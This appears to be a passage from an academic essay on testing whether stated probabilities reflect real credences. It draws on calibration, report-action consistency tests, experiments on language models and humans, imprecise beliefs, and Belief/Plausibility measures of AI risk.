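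The researcher can also check whether different methods give the same number. Zihlmann's participants failed this check, since their answers depended on how many categories the question offered. However, methods can agree because they share a distortion. If money is worth less to a forecaster when the claim is true, a ticket, a quadratic score and a price list will all understate her credence by the same amount. For such cases, Tsakas suggests testing only whether she misreported her credence, without trying to measure it. The extra evidence is whether she would take an action that changes the probability of the event, and it works only if the action doesn't also change how she values the outcomes.

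### Why good calibration is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for her other numbers. Suppose an official assesses 200 models before a test and reports a 0.31 chance of a pass for each. Her private credence in a pass is 0.60 for half of the models, whose release she delays, and 0.02 for the other half, which she releases.

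| | Delayed | Released | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Her report | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Her credence | 0.60 | 0.02 | |
| Share that pass | 60% | 2% | 31% |

Her reports are perfectly calibrated, and every one of them is false.

### Checking reports against actions

The table also shows how to catch this official. Among models with the same report, her decisions predict which ones pass, so she must know something that she left out of the report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this into an exact condition. Write r for the report, a for the action and y for the result. If r is the person's credence, then

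P(y = pass | r, a) = P(y = pass | r).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.31, while the left-hand side is 0.60 after a delay and 0.02 after a release.

The condition follows from a simple model of choice in which what a person knows about the result affects her actions only through her credence. Once her credence is fixed, any remaining variation in her actions comes from mood, carelessness or other things unrelated to the result. The researcher doesn't need to know what she values, but he does have to assume that her values depend only on the action and the result. A dollar may, for example, be worth more to her after a pass than after a failure. The assumption fails if she distrusts one developer and delays all its models whatever her credence about their results. If those models also pass more often than she expects, her actions will predict the results even though she reports her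 credence honestly.

Someone who announces random numbers and decides by tossing a coin would satisfy the equation. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as her reported probability of a pass rises, her choices shift towards actions that are better if the model passes. They prove that her behaviour could have come from a roughly rational person who really holds the reported credences if and only if both conditions hold. They describe meeting both conditions as closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving it, because a skilled deceiver could act in line with her false reports.

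The conditions also can't detect a consistent change of scale. If the official halves every credence before reporting it, models with the same report still share the same credence, so her actions add no information beyond her report. To detect the halving, the researcher needs choices with known payoffs. If she reports 0.15 but accepts a bet that is worth taking only above 0.20, the bet conflicts with her report. But he then has to assume again that money is worth the same to her either way.

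An honest person can also fail the test because she rounds. Suppose she reports credences of 0.28 and 0.34 as 0.3, but delays a release only when her credence is above 0.33. Her decisions will then reveal the difference that rounding hid. The researcher should therefore look at how much her actions improve predictions, not just whether they do. The test also requires observed outcomes, so it can check a forecaster's credences in evaluation results but not her credence in a hidden capability.

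### Language models as the believers

Researchers have recently developed these tests on language models, which can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering it. Yamin and colleagues gave four models 200 cases in each of four medical tasks and repeated each case five times. They asked for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

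None of the 16 combinations of model and task satisfied the equation, though the failures were mostly modest. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the diagnosis reduced the squared error by 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. In five combinations, including the decision reduced the error by less than 1% or increased it. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the dependence. Choices clearly moved in the right direction with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly broke the rule in only one.

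Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' estimates were coherent, using the same condition that a forecaster's estimates before and after a test must satisfy. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily do well on this one, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

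Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred each model's belief from many answers instead of one. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they gave each language model 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rougher judgement of likelihood, and 13 for a decision. They then fitted a statistical model that treated all 16 answers as depending on a single hidden number, the inferred belief.

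For the most capable models, the belief inferred from all the other answers predicted answers that Smolin and Wilder had held back, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of this predictive performance for the best models, counting only performance above chance, but it was a much poorer summary for weak models.

This measure depends on whether the predictions put cases in the right order, so a model that halved all its probabilities could still score well. Smolin and Wilder tested the scale of the probabilities separately by describing the same decision in three ways. For a cut-off of 20%, they told a model that it should act if the probability exceeded 20%, that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would gain four points or lose one. The strongest model they examined in detail came closest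 to the intended cut-off under all three descriptions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was described as a bet. A researcher who offered them only bets would have underestimated their stated probabilities.

### Models that wager on other models

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three language models predict whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only made predictions. In the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency at even odds, starting with a million. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance, but larger bets were right more often:

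| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Todasco concludes that stakes reveal a model's confidence. They probably do to some extent, but part of the link between large stakes and correct predictions could have another cause. The models had to cover 150 bets per round from their bankroll, which limited the average stake to about 6,700 in the first round. By the fourth, average bankrolls had grown enough to allow about 29,000. Accuracy also rose over the rounds, from 75% to 87%, as the models learned which of the others were weak. Large stakes and correct predictions would therefore tend to occur together even if the models chose their stakes at random within each round.

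The experiment also measures accuracy, not fidelity, because the models stated no probabilities to compare with their stakes. A stake can't easily be converted into a probability. In one run, a model bet a single unit on every question in the first round and was right 70% of the time. The one-unit bets might have reflected caution about the game rather than doubt about every answer.

### What changes with human subjects

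A language model can state a probability in one conversation and make a decision in another, but a person remembers the probability she has just stated, and thinking about it may change what she does. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, had pairs of students play a simple game 36 times. One player could win $3.80 if the pair's choices matched in one way and 20 cents if they matched in the other. Some players were paid under a quadratic scoring rule to report the probability of their partner's next move, some guessed the move without payment, and the rest did neither. Reporting probabilities changed how the player with the lopsided payoffs played. The published version, Rutström and Wilcox (2009), adds that this happened only in early rounds and only with the scoring rule.

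Paying for a forecast can also distort the forecaster's actions. An official paid for accurately forecasting the consequences of her own decision has a reason to choose the option whose consequences are easiest to forecast. Experimenters often try to keep tasks separate by paying for only one, chosen at random, but *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) shows this isn't always enough.

People also seem to act on their stated beliefs less reliably than the best language models do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found that in almost half of 14 games with three options each, people did not choose the best option given their stated beliefs. Those beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. In the studies that Wolff and Folli collected, people acted on their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. Schotter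 and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, still conclude from a survey of experiments that elicited beliefs are meaningful. These figures are compatible with that conclusion, since guessing would pick the best of three options only a third of the time.

The equation in Yamin and colleagues' test would be hard to apply to experts on dangerous capabilities. It needs many decisions with similar reports and known results, and an expert may assess only a dozen models in several years. Pooling experts would help only if they knew and valued similar things. Many existing datasets also lack either the decisions, the reports or the results. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses experiments in which 52 people stated probabilities about which of two cups a sample came from, but never had to choose a cup. Choices without reports are also insufficient, because a yes-or-no choice alone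 doesn't fully identify the belief behind it.

### Whether there is one number to find

All these tests assume that the forecaster has a credence to report. Suppose she will buy a ticket on a pass for up to $0.20, will sell one for $0.45 or more, and prefers not to trade at prices in between. Her credence may be *imprecise*, meaning that it covers the range from 0.20 to 0.45 and she regards no number in the range as better supported than the others. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends such beliefs and points out that a best guess someone is forced to name need not be her actual belief. A price list with a single switching point forces the forecaster to name one, so it might produce 0.31 both from her and from someone who is sure of that number.

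A forecaster with a precise credence will still set her buying price below her selling price if she suspects that the person offering the bet has seen the result, so a gap between the two prices doesn't prove that her credence is imprecise. The researcher needs to rule out this suspicion, for instance by having the prices set before anyone runs the test.

Another possibility is that people construct an answer when someone asks for it. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, argue that the brain estimates probabilities by sampling possibilities, so the answer depends on which ones come to mind. In Wolff and Folli's version, a person draws one value from a spread of possible credences each time she needs one, and draws again when she acts. Let ε be the chance that a draw falls on the opposite side of a cut-off from her average. Her report and her action then agree with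 probability

ε² + (1 − ε)².

A delay becomes worthwhile at a credence of 0.33. If a forecaster's draws average 0.40 but a fifth of them fall below 0.33, ε is 0.2. Her report and her decision will then fall on the same side of that threshold only 68% of the time, even though she is honest throughout.

Wolff and Folli's data fit this account. People whose choice had matched their first report were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box as least likely to lose in their second report. In a further experiment, people who said they were more certain also acted more consistently, though the effect was small. But this experiment left out 30 of 110 participants because, at least half the time, they had picked the box they considered *most* likely to lose. Sampling can hardly explain such consistent mistakes, which look more like misunderstanding.

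Something similar happens in language models that reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder sampled five lines of reasoning for each case from two models, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Averaging many answers would give a steadier number, but any particular decision might follow from a line of reasoning that led to a different probability. For people, the average may likewise be the best summary of a spread of possible credences without being the credence on which any single choice was based.

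### Belief, plausibility and the need to decide

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. A die might have three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides nobody has seen. Based on the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and 4/6 its *Plausibility*, using terms from a theory of evidence in which certainty for and against a claim doesn't have to add up to 1.

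An expert's view of a catastrophe then becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Very different experts can share a probability:

| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
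| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers could show where people disagree. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Mathematically, the two groups could have the same Belief in extinction and differ only in how strong they think the evidence against it is, though Lohn doubts that this was so.

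The two questions seem useful, but the calculations are less convincing. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, C/(C + N) gives a probability of 1. Combining experts' views is also difficult. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32, but it falls to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, that experts have had more practice with probabilities, and that nobody knows which numbers would be more accurate. The new numbers are also reports, so their fidelity is just as doubtful.

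Defenders of ordinary probability think it makes sense to give a single number even for one-off events like an AI catastrophe, as *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues. The most practical argument is that decisions force a trade-off anyway. Suppose an official assigns a Belief of 0.1 and a Plausibility of 0.7 to a model being dangerous. She must still release the model or delay it, and delay is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 0.33. Whichever she chooses, she acts like someone whose credence is either above or below 0.33.

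This shows that she has to weigh the possibilities somehow, but not that she had a number in mind before she chose. Defenders of imprecise credences accept that she must choose, but say that when neither option is better across her whole range of credences, she can decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to expose people to danger. A researcher who then inferred from her delay that her credence was above 0.33 would mistake her sense of duty for a belief about the model.

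Knowing how much an official knows could still help, because one who knows little has more reason to pay for another test before deciding. But she can express this in probabilities too. If she says 0.25 today, 0.60 after a pass and 0.05 after a failure, she shows how much she expects to learn from the test.
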